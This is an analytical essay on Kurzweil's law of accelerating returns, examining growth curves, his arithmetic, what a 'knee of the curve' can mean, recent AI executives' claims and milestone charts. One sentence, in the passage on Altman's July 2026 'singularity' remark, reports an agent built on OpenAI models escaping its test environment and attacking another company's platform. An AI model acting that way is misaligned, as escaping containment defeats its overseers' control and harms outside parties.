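# The "knee of the curve" and the paradigm shift rate as signs of where a technology stands

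## Growth curves and the law of accelerating returns

Some forecasters use the "knee of the curve" and the "paradigm shift rate" to judge where a technology stands and what will happen to it next. The knee is where a growth curve appears to turn sharply upward. The paradigm shift rate is the rate at which fundamental changes of method occur or spread. Both terms are known mainly through Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on early machines for reading printed text and has published technology forecasts since the late 1980s.

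Forecasters typically start from a quantity that has risen for years, such as the number of computers on the Internet or the calculations per second that a thousand dollars will buy, and ask whether the rise shows that some larger transition has begun. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that the world was already in the early stages of a transition that would end in the "Singularity", a future period of technical change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. Nineteen years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, he placed the early 2020s on "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". Whether such statements can be true depends first on which curve the quantity follows.

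### Five kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, so its doubling time stays constant. In double exponential growth, the exponent grows exponentially, and the doubling time keeps shrinking. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity's size so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, also called an S-curve or sigmoid, begins almost exponentially, slows, and levels off at a ceiling.

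The shape of a growth curve depends on how the speed of growth changes with the size already reached. Yakovenko (2025) sets out the standard equations in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, while fitting twelve thousand years of population data. Growth is exponential if its speed is proportional to the size N, and hyperbolic if its speed is proportional to N². The logistic curve comes from multiplying the exponential rule by (1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling. While N is small, this factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The curve stops steepening and starts to flatten at its inflection point, which is half the ceiling, and growth stops at N = K.

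The table gives one example of each. All five start at 1, and the caret marks a power.

| Curve | Formula | t = 0 | t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 6 | t = 8 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Double exponential | 2^(10 × (1.1^t − 1)) | 1 | 4.3 | 25 | 210 | 2,770 | 62,750 |
| Hyperbolic | 10 / (10 − t) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite |
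| Logistic (ceiling 100) | 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) | 1 | 3.9 | 14 | 39 | 72 | 91 |

At t = 8 the hyperbola is the lowest of the five curves, but at t = 10 it has no finite value. Its first doubling takes 5 periods, its second 2.5 and its third 1.25. At t = 2 the logistic curve is only 3% below the exponential, although the logistic approaches a limit of 100 and the exponential grows without limit.

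On an ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts, linear growth is a straight line and exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then very steep. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth is a straight line on this axis, and linear growth bends towards the horizontal. Logistic growth is straight at first and then flattens out, while double exponential and hyperbolic growth both bend upward, with the hyperbolic curve approaching the vertical.

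Yakovenko plotted world population on a logarithmic axis, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points lie close to such a line from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, when the population took roughly three thousand years to triple. After that they rise above the line, so growth was faster than exponential. To test whether it was hyperbolic, he plotted the inverse of population, 1/N, which falls in a straight line to zero if growth is hyperbolic. From about 1800 to 2000 the points follow a line that reaches zero in 2030. They depart from it after 2000, and Yakovenko now expects population to peak around 2030, the year in which the hyperbolic formula gives an infinite population.

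Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, uses the Internet to show how the choice of axis affects an observer's perception of growth. In the 1980s the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the general public did not notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time, and the effect was conspicuous. The two steps are identical on a logarithmic axis because both are fourfold increases. Kurzweil concludes that the boom of the mid-1990s surprised only people who had a linear chart in mind, a habit he calls the "intuitive linear" view. Any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so people assume that the recent pace will stay constant. Kurzweil is right about perception, but the boom was predictable from the logarithmic chart only for someone who also assumed that the line would stay straight, and the chart alone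 does not show whether growth is approaching a ceiling.

Kurzweil uses the word "Singularity" as a metaphor. He introduces it with the function 1/x, a hyperbola that grows beyond any limit as x approaches zero, but in his account growth rates become extreme while staying finite, and in the 2024 book he repeats that exponential growth "does not imply infinity". A hyperbola fitted to data would give a date, the year in which the formula becomes infinite, but an exponential has no such year, so the forecaster has to bring in a threshold from outside. The 2001 essay does so by comparing computing power with an estimate of the capacity of the human brain.

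### The premises of the law

Kurzweil expects the curves to keep rising because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Goodreads' *The Age of Spiritual Machines Quotes* reproduces his statement of it from the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*: "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up". He means that time speeds up in the sense that the interval between important events gets shorter. The 2001 essay breaks the law into a series of claims about any "evolutionary process", which for him includes both the evolution of living things and the development of technology.

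Kurzweil argues that feedback makes the rate of progress grow exponentially, because each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods that the next stage uses. DNA gave evolution a way to record its results, and much later, brains made a toolmaking species possible. In a talk published on the website Edge, Kurzweil recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire. By the time of the talk, a designer set some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

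Exponential growth requires a particular strength of feedback, as the small mathematical model in Kurzweil's essay shows. He assumes that computing power per unit of cost is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that new knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which makes its growth exponential. This result depends on the second assumption. If knowledge accumulated with the square root of computing power, it would grow with the square of time, and its doubling time would lengthen. If it accumulated with the square of computing power, its growth would be hyperbolic. Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. Someone who thinks that each improvement is harder to find than the last would lean toward a slower rate. The fact that tools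 help to build better tools is compatible with both views.

Next come resources. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, more money flows into improving it, and this produces what Kurzweil calls a second level of exponential growth. His formula for it contains a slip. The printed result has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which he calls a double exponential, but a power of a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression is only b^(cdt²). That outruns any ordinary exponential, yet its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, where a double exponential needs a fixed factor. The slip does not hurt the premise, since his equations, solved correctly, do give a double exponential if spending rises exponentially. The formula that he fits to the data is also a true one:

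calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This curve's doubling time falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. This roughly matches Kurzweil's summary, in which computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end.

Extended to 2023, the same formula gives a doubling time of eleven months for computing power per dollar and growth of about 220,000-fold since 2005. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports growth of about 11,200-fold since the 2005 book appeared and a doubling time of about sixteen months, and he describes the long-run trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Rapid exponential growth therefore continued, but the growth rate did not keep rising, even though the industry had plenty of money in those years. That counts against treating the second level,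 the growth of the growth rate, as a standing law, at least for this measure.

The third element is the paradigm, which Kurzweil uses to mean a basic method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* describes each paradigm as following an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the method exhausts its potential. As growth levels off, pressure builds for a replacement and research money moves towards it. The successor is usually already in use in some niche. Around 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still maintain a vacuum inside them, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. The change from one basic method to another is a "paradigm shift", and it starts a new S-curve. In this account, overall exponential growth is a series of S-curves,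 each starting as the last one flattens.

Kurzweil attributes exponential growth to a cascade of successive methods, so he can accept the most common objection to exponential forecasts, that nothing grows forever, while applying it only to individual methods. But a cascade is exponential only if each new ceiling is a multiple of the one before and the successors arrive on time. If the ceilings rose by equal amounts at equal intervals, growth would be close to linear. Kurzweil's main evidence that successors do arrive is the history of computing, in which he counts five paradigms.

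Critics expect technology as a whole to grow exponentially only until its resources are exhausted, just as rabbits released in Australia multiply until they run out of food and space. Kurzweil replies with the law's last premise, that an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: its own growing order, meaning the ever better tools it makes for itself, and the variety of the surrounding world, which supplies new options. He grants that matter and energy will eventually limit computation, but expects the limit to matter only after the twenty-first century. His reply applies better to ideas and options than to factories, power and capital, which are scarce long before computation nears any physical limit. In 2024 he stated the law more modestly, applying it to information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier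 to design.

### A doubling every decade

Kurzweil concluded in 2001 that the paradigm shift rate, by which he meant the overall rate of technical progress, was doubling approximately every decade. The twenty-first century would therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the first hundred of those years would take only 25 calendar years.

It is easy to check the sums. Set the rate of progress at 1 in the starting year, so that one calendar year then yields one "year of progress". If the rate doubles every ten years, it stands at 2^(t/10) after t years. Adding it up continuously over T years gives

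total progress = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1) ≈ 14.43 × (2^(T/10) − 1)

If the rate of progress doubles continuously every decade, a century brings 10/ln 2 × 1,023, or about 14,800, years of progress at the starting rate. Kurzweil's higher figure comes from counting each decade at its final rate, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives half that, 10,230. Using final rates also produces his estimate of 25 years for a century's worth of progress, since ten years at double the starting rate, ten at four times and five at eight times give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. With continuous doubling, 25 years bring only 67 years of progress, and reaching 100 takes about 30 years.

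For the twentieth century, the shortcut gives 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, while the continuous sum gives 14.4. Kurzweil's 2005 book uses the figure of 20, and his 2001 essay uses 25. The ratio between the two centuries is the same with either method. If the rate doubles every decade, it grows by a factor of 1,024 in a century, and Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times as much change as the twentieth is correct.

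Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 is best taken as an order of magnitude, because the uncertainty in the doubling time, which he gives as "approximately" a decade, matters more than any of these discrepancies. A doubling every nine and a half years would give 20,200 years of progress in the century, close to his figure. A doubling every twelve years would give about 5,600, and every fifteen years about 2,200. Kurzweil also says that the acceleration is itself growing exponentially, and any shortening of the doubling time would push the total above the 14,800 years that a constant ten-year doubling gives.

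A different passage in the 2005 book matters more, because it blurs two kinds of curve. Kurzweil writes there that the next twenty years' worth of progress will take fourteen years, to 2014, and the twenty after that only seven. His numbers are close to those for a rate of progress that doubles every decade, under which successive portions of that size take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. But if a reader assumes that each portion takes half as long as the last, the next two take three and a half years and one and three-quarters, and the growth is no longer exponential. Those intervals add up to 28 years, so the rate of progress would be infinite in 2028. "Paradigm shifts come twice as fast" can mean either that the rate doubles every decade, which is exponential growth, or that it doubles with every fixed amount of progress, which is hyperbolic growth.

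### The missing unit of progress

The arithmetic also depends on treating a "year of progress" as a quantity that can be added up. Computing has a unit, calculations per second per dollar, so anyone with old price lists can dispute the trend. Kurzweil distinguishes that trend from the paradigm shift rate. He says that information technologies double in power about every year, while the rate of paradigm shift doubles every decade. The claim about 20,000 years rests on the slower doubling, which has no comparable unit because progress "at today's rate" is measured only against itself. Showing that the rate has doubled would require measuring the progress of two different decades on the same scale.

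Kurzweil's first candidate for such a scale was order, which he defines as information that fits a purpose. For example, the purpose of a living thing is to survive, and the purpose of a stock-trading program is to make money. Order can increase while complexity decreases, as when a simple theory replaces several complicated ones. These distinctions are sensible, but fitness for survival and fitness for making money have no common measure, so order cannot be added up across technologies. The cultural critic Edward Rothstein saw this difficulty early, at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), where he called the argument from order and chaos extremely suggestive, "if indeed this is something that can be formalized".

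Kurzweil describes the paradigm shift rate in more than one way. In the 2005 book it is the rate at which people change fundamental technical approaches, which is a frequency. But his examples often concern the time an innovation takes to spread, such as about a century for the printing press and a few years for mobile phones and the World Wide Web. Either measure gives "the overall rate of technical progress" only if every paradigm shift contributes roughly the same amount of progress. If shifts came twice as often and each mattered half as much, the rate of progress would stay the same. His list gives little reason to think the shifts are equal, since it ranges from the first cells and the change from biology to technology to the mobile phone.

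## What the knee of a curve can mean

Kurzweil has been saying for more than two decades that we are reaching the knee of the curve. In a panel discussion printed as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that exponential trends start so slowly that nothing seems to be happening, until they reach the knee and there is "a veritable explosion". He added that "we're now achieving that knee of the curve" in many areas. In March 2025, he said of AI, "We're at the knee of the curve", at a mobile-industry fair in Barcelona, according to a transcript in the online collection *Ray Kurzweil*.

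The two statements are 23 years apart. At the sixteen-month doubling time that Kurzweil reports, computing power per dollar would double about 17 times in that period, growing more than 100,000-fold. The two statements therefore cannot refer to the same point on that curve. Both could still be true if they concern different technologies, or if the knee is not a point on the curve. People use the word for a visible bend in a chart, for a level at which a technology's effects become large, and for a real increase in the growth rate, and each meaning requires different evidence.

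### The visible bend

On an ordinary axis, the eye picks out a corner between the flat and the steep part of an exponential. Mathematicians measure how sharply a curve turns at a point by its curvature, so the natural place for the corner is where curvature peaks. For y = Ae^(kt), with slope s = kAe^(kt), the formula is

curvature = k × s / (1 + s²)^(3/2)

Curvature is tiny on the left, where the curve is almost flat, and on the right, where it is almost vertical. Setting the derivative of curvature with respect to the slope s to zero gives 1 + s² = 3s², so curvature peaks at s = 1/√2, an angle of about 35 degrees.

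That slope is measured in centimetres up per centimetre across, so it depends on how many computers or dollars the person drawing the chart assigned to each centimetre. Stretching the vertical scale by a factor of 1,000 makes the curve 1,000 times steeper everywhere. The 35-degree point then moves about ten doublings earlier, to where the slope used to be 1,000 times smaller, although the technology has not changed. There is no natural choice of scale, because years and calculations per second have no common unit.

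In practice, people choose the scale that makes the data fill the page, so the position of the bend depends on where the chart ends. On a square chart whose vertical axis starts at zero, a curve covering n doublings bends log₂(√2 × n × ln 2) doublings before the right-hand edge. With ten doublings, the bend is 3.3 doublings before the edge, at about a tenth of the final height. If a quantity doubles every year, its curve bends in the second half of 1996 on a chart from 1990 to 2000, and in the second half of 2021 on a chart from 2015 to 2025. Adding earlier data makes the bend look more recent, because its distance from the edge falls from a third of the chart's width with ten doublings to 13% with forty.

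The writer Kevin Kelly made this argument against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay in The Technium, his online book in progress. Kelly wrote that anyone who identifies the singularity with the near-vertical part of an exponential will find it at whatever end point they choose. He later added charts by Philip Winston. In the first, the curve rises steeply thirty years ahead. When Winston extends it by ten years, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and the curve looks vertical near the new end point. Kelly concluded that the singularity is "always near" and therefore meaningless.

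Kelly's argument refutes the idea that the visible bend marks a special point on the curve, but his conclusion is too broad. Special events can still happen in the world the curve describes, even if the curve has no special point. Kelly himself counts language and writing as real transitions, though people could recognise them only afterwards.

The bend becomes well defined once someone fixes the window of data. In 2011, Ville Satopää and colleagues published Kneedle, a method of finding it for engineers who tune computer systems. The algorithm smooths the data, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, and looks for the point vertically farthest from the diagonal. A sensitivity setting determines how far the curve must turn back towards the diagonal before the point counts. Two people who use the same data and settings get the same answer.

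However, the position of this knee depends on the range of data included. For ten doublings of pure exponential growth, the point furthest from the diagonal lies 2.8 doublings before the end. With ten more doublings of data, it lies 3.8 doublings before the new end, so the knee has moved by nine doublings. This matters little to an engineer whose server has a fixed range of loads, but it matters to a forecaster, whose data cover a longer period every year.

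Engineers also tend to mean nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil means. *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (2024) uses "knee" for a point on a curve that bends downward and "elbow" for a point on one that bends upward. The knee is where further spending stops being worth the extra performance. By this usage, an exponential has an elbow, and a technology at its knee has reached diminishing returns.

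Kurzweil sometimes presents the knee as a fact about observers. At a talk described in *Kurzweil @ Microsoft* (2005), he said that people often fail to see exponential growth until a "knee point". The attendee who wrote the report placed this point, where everyone realises that the growth was never linear, at about 9 on the horizontal axis of a chart. People may well notice growth suddenly, but when they do depends on how large a change has to be before it affects them, and the shape of the curve doesn't determine that size.

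### A threshold of impact

Kurzweil's reply to Kelly depends on such a level. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that, mathematically, it "looks the same everywhere", but wrote that it is nonetheless explosive once the curve reaches "transformative levels". In his Internet example, three doublings from 10,000 nodes interested only a few thousand scientists. Ten years later, the same three doublings from a level 1,000 times higher, 10 million nodes, had far greater consequences.

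This meaning is coherent, and Kelly's argument does not apply to it. Effects need not be proportional to the quantity on the chart, so steady growth can have sudden results. In an old riddle, a patch of water lilies doubles in area every day and covers a pond on day 30, killing everything else in the water. The lilies cover less than 1% of the pond on day 23 and half of it on day 29. They double on the last day just as they did on every earlier day. The date they cover the pond depends on its size, so it cannot be worked out from the doubling time alone.

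The same holds for a technology. If a quantity stands at Q today and doubles every D years, it reaches a level L after

time to threshold = D × log₂(L / Q)

An error in L by a factor f therefore shifts the date by D × log₂ f. If the true threshold is 100 times higher than the forecaster thought, the date comes 6.6 doublings later. That is about 2.4 years with a doubling time of 4.3 months, but 66 years with the ten-year doubling time that Kurzweil gives for the paradigm shift rate. Underestimating the threshold thus causes a shorter delay when growth is fast, provided that the growth continues for the extra doublings.

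Kurzweil's best-known threshold is the computing power needed to reproduce the functions of the human brain. In his reply to Kelly, he uses four methods to estimate it at 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, and he adopts the upper figure to be conservative. At a sixteen-month doubling time, this hundredfold range amounts to nearly nine years, which is tolerable in a forecast several decades ahead. But Kurzweil stresses that these figures cover only hardware and that software needs a separate analysis. The step from capable machines to a transformed society needs a further analysis, and the uncertainty there may be much larger than a factor of 100.

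There may be no threshold for the economy as a whole. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book with a new introduction about AI. The crucial number, in his view, is the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity e, total spending varies as the price to the power 1 − e. At an elasticity of exactly 1, extra purchases offset each price cut, so spending stays the same. If the price falls a thousandfold, an elasticity of 1.2 multiplies spending by four, while an elasticity of 0.8 cuts it to a quarter.

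Quiggin writes that for decades the elasticity has been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. The Internet rose during those decades and passed a threshold in daily life in the 1990s, but there was no matching threshold in information technology's share of the economy. Quiggin thinks either superintelligent agents could grow to take over the economy, or AI could transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. In late November 2026 he found the more limited outcome "a bit more plausible", but added that no one can tell for sure.

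### A change in the growth rate

A knee can also be a change in the growth rate. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year and then starts to double every six months. On an ordinary axis, this is hard to distinguish from the normal upturn of an exponential, but on a logarithmic axis the line becomes twice as steep. Multiplying every value by 1,000 moves the whole line up without changing the date at which it steepens. The same rescaling would move the visible bend of a steady exponential on an ordinary axis. Analysts who find such a date by fitting separate lines before and after it call it a breakpoint.

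The growth rate of a total can change even if each of its parts grows at a constant rate. For example, research might consist of human work, which starts at 1,000 units and doubles every two years, and automated work, which starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. After ten years, automated work is still only 3% of the total, and the total grows at almost the same rate as human work. The two are about equal after twenty years. After thirty, automated work makes up 97% of the total, which now doubles about once a year. On a logarithmic plot, the total bends upward gradually between years ten and thirty. An analyst who fitted two straight lines to it would assign a single date to a change that took about two decades.

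Kurzweil does not seem to mean a break of this kind. In an October 2024 interview, also transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him whether self-improving AI would lead to a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in capability. Kurzweil answered, "No, but it's going to be exponential". His law includes a gradual rise in the growth rate, but this would make a logarithmic plot curve slightly upward along its whole length, without a corner.

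Two other terms, "inflection point" and "finite-time singularity", often stand in for the knee. The table sets them beside its three meanings.

| Term | What happens there | On a logarithmic axis | In a pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee as visible bend | The drawn curve seems to turn upward | Nothing | Depends on the drawing |
| Knee as threshold | The quantity reaches a level with large effects | The line crosses a level chosen from outside | Every level above the start is crossed once |
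| Knee as change in growth rate (breakpoint) | Growth becomes faster | The line becomes steeper | None |
| Inflection point of a logistic curve | The curve starts to flatten, at half the ceiling | The slope has fallen to half its initial value | None |
| Finite-time singularity | The formula reaches infinity | The line becomes vertical | None |

In everyday speech, "inflection point" often means an upturn, which reverses the mathematical sense. A logistic curve grows fastest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling, and its growth slows from then on. The ceiling also gives an S-curve a natural scale that an exponential lacks, so the physicist Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, looks for the knee on an S-curve.

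A finite-time singularity requires doubling times that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, describes scientific discovery as doubling about every 15 years, with a diminishing doubling period, which makes growth faster than exponential and possibly hyperbolic. In double exponential growth, successive doubling times eventually shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum has no limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last, the sum is finite and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

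The most famous such date, now past, is Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not expect this and was using the equation to get attention. The date depends on the growth law continuing to hold, not on the scale of the chart, as a visible bend does. Yakovenko's plots show that population had left the hyperbolic path by the early 2000s.

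Extending Kurzweil's steps of fourteen and seven years can easily turn an exponential into a singularity by accident. In *Appendix L*, an online appendix about Kurzweil, the historian Michael Bess keeps halving the steps until the fifteenth fits all the technological change of the twentieth century into about eight hours. Bess attributes this to the nature of exponential trends, but the repeated halving makes the growth hyperbolic. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil says, the fifteenth step still takes about eleven months.

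### Event horizons, foothills and the end of the exponential

The heads of AI companies seldom use the word "knee", but in 2025 and 2026 they described the present with similar images. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by saying that "we are past the event horizon". He was claiming that we have crossed a threshold, since an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Later in the essay, he described technological progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

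The second remark is correct for any exponential. Over the next five doublings, a quantity gains 31 times its present size, while over the last five it gained only 97% of its present size. This is true at every point on the curve, so the remark cannot support the claim that the world has just passed a horizon.

Altman also wrote that if AI lets people do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different". Those speeds are 10 and 120 times the present one. If the speed of research already grows exponentially, it reaches them after 3.3 and 6.9 doublings without any change in the growth rate. Altman's scenario involves a change in the growth rate only if research reaches those speeds sooner than it would have at the old doubling time.

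Thresholds have the advantage that a forecaster can name them in advance. In his essay, Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that "can figure out novel insights". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was telling officials in Washington that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Altman was right about both the capability and the year.

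"Singularity" is a much vaguer threshold. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it, wrote much the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported both remarks and an objection from Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group. An agent built on OpenAI models had just escaped its test environment and attacked another company's platform. Jackson said that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that neither had happened. He and Altman could agree on every measurement of AI progress and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun, because they define it differently.

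Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has come closest to describing the classic knee. At Davos in January 2026, he spoke of "how the exponential turns upward" (*Country of geniuses in a data center*, Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said that it seems very slow, speeds up a little, and "then it just zooms past you", and that "we're on the precipice". The word "you" implies the missing threshold, which is a person's own level. An exponential takes 6.6 doublings to climb from 1% of that level to the level itself, and another 6.6 to reach a hundred times it. The growth rate is the same throughout, but the technology exceeds the person's level only in the second stretch.

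A few weeks later Amodei said the world was "near the end of the exponential", in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The upturn and the end both refer to a level of AI that he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and thought it might be only one or two years away. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects the same level if scaling laws, the regular relation between computing power and AI capability, hold for "a year or two longer". This forecast depends on the trend continuing and on the level being where Amodei thinks it is, but doesn't require growth to speed up.

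In the interview with Patel, Amodei showed how close together such levels can be. He had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of the lines of code, and he said this had since happened at Anthropic and some other places. But he called it "a very weak criterion" and listed stronger ones: all the lines of code, 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, all of today's tasks, and finally a 90% fall in the demand for engineers. People had mistaken his forecast of the weakest for a forecast of the strongest. He also distinguished the growth of AI's abilities from its spread through the economy, which he sees as another fast exponential that lags the first. AI can therefore reach a threshold of capability and a threshold of economic impact at different dates, even if both trends are perfectly smooth.

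Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, used a gentler image when he ended Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that by singularity he meant "the era that we're in". In a conversation reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that people would realise in ten years that they had been in the foothills. A chart with a linear axis cannot confirm this, because the present will look low and flat after ten more years of exponential growth, whatever else happens. His claim can be tested if he means that particular effects will have appeared by then, or that the growth rate will have risen.

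Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, which would be a change in the growth rate. It reports that the industry has not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds more powerful successors with little human guidance. People still choose the research goals and validate the results. Amodei takes a similar position in an essay from January 2026, which the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood quotes at length. Amodei describes progress so far as "a smooth, unyielding increase", which would mean that the curve has had no knee yet. He also thinks that AI may be one or two years from building its next generation autonomously, which could produce a real knee.

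The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in 2026 that delegating tasks to AI, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress are separate achievements, and that none guarantees the next. He cites software development as a precedent, because many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but, by his account, release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because the work that links one task to another is hard to specify.

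Narayanan's precedent shows that a field can pass a dramatic threshold without a matching jump in its rate of progress. It is weaker as a forecast for AI research, because better software seldom speeds up the writing of the next software by much, whereas a better AI model can do more of the work of building its successor. If people keep doing a fixed share of that work, they limit the gain. When AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Speeding it up further then depends on reducing the human share.

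## Measuring the paradigm shift rate by the gaps between milestones

If the paradigm shift rate is how often fundamental changes occur, the obvious way to measure it is to list the changes and count the years between them. Forecasters call these changes milestones, meaning major turning points in the history of life or technology. They plot the gap between each milestone and the next against how long ago the earlier one happened, using logarithmic scales on both axes because the ages run from billions of years to decades. In one widely used list, agriculture is 11,000 years old and the wheel and writing are 4,907 years old, so the gap after agriculture is 6,093 years. The gap between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution is 314 years.

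The best-known plot of this kind is "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Its 22 points run from the origin of life, which came two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, which came fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration, with biological evolution leading directly into technology. His source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cite studies of microfossils and early humans for the older dates, and an encyclopedia and a computer museum's timeline for some of the recent ones. These sources support the dates but do not explain why he chose those events. For example, he counts complex cells and multicellular organisms as one event, but the computer and the personal computer as two.

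### Fifteen lists and one compiler

Kurzweil expected readers to suspect that he had picked events to fit the line, so he plotted fifteen lists of key events together, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points form a thicker band with the same slope, and he concluded that the acceleration does not depend on his choice of events.

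The lists are less independent than they look, because Kurzweil took them from the work of Theodore Modis. Thirteen are data sets that Modis compiled for his own study, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). Another, by Richard Coren, is in an appendix to that paper, and the last is a later list by Modis. Modis assigned the exact dates for Sagan, the museum and the biochemist Paul Boyer, and he says that the other twelve lists influenced his own. He also dropped Boyer's last two entries, in which humans devastate the environment and then disappear, because he considered them futuristic.

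Several of the lists cover only fossils or human origins and stop long before the present. Only five of the thirteen contain a dated event from the last thousand years, apart from entries for the present itself. Modis added his own list partly because he needed data on the twentieth century, which only Sagan's list otherwise covered. The recent end of the line, which matters most to a forecaster, depends mainly on one person's judgement.

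Modis acknowledges a further problem with Sagan's list. The gaps between its events reflect the units of the calendar year into which Sagan compressed the history of the universe. One day in that calendar stands for about 41 million years, and one second for about 475 years. Between 620 million and 41 million years ago, his events come 38 to 50 million years apart, or about one per calendar day. From 4,800 years ago to the present, they come every 400 to 500 years, or about one per calendar second. Taken literally, the later gaps would mean that change did not accelerate between the first dynasties of Egypt and the space age.

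### Why the line is straight

Even a well-chosen list would probably give a straight line, because the two axes are not independent. If the next milestone's age is a fraction r of this one's, then

gap = age × (1 − r)

The gap between a milestone and the next one can't exceed the first milestone's age, because the next one has already happened. If r, the next milestone's age divided by the first's, rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the gap falls from 90% of the first milestone's age to 40%. On a chart that covers nine or ten tenfold steps, this moves the point by about a third of a step. The points therefore stay near a diagonal as long as the list has at least one event, but not too many, in each tenfold span of time.

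Modis combined his thirteen lists into a set of "canonical" milestones, which Kurzweil also plotted. The published version has 27 milestones and therefore 26 gaps, which range from six billion years to 45 years. However, every gap is between 34% and 90% of the milestone's age. The chart mainly shows that people who list great events spread them fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude between the distant past and today.

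People who list milestones may place them closer together toward the present because history has accelerated, or because they know and care more about recent events. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised the second possibility about his own data in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He had found that breakthroughs in computing came about twice as fast each time: the mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage's programmable machine about two centuries later, the theory and construction of general computers a century after that, and the Web in 1990. By this pattern, the next radical change was due by 2015, and the series would converge between 2030 and 2040. But he asked whether the pattern was only a by-product of how people allocate memory to past events. If they remember twice as many events per century from a period half as old, the gaps between those events will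 be proportional to their age, whatever actually happened.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a similar doubt in Edge's *Postscript Re* (2000), a sequel to an essay criticising Kurzweil and others. He questioned whether such trends can predict anything or merely connect points that someone has selected. He saw bursts of achievement in particular sciences, such as physics around 1900 and biology a century later, but no inexorable acceleration in fundamental discovery.

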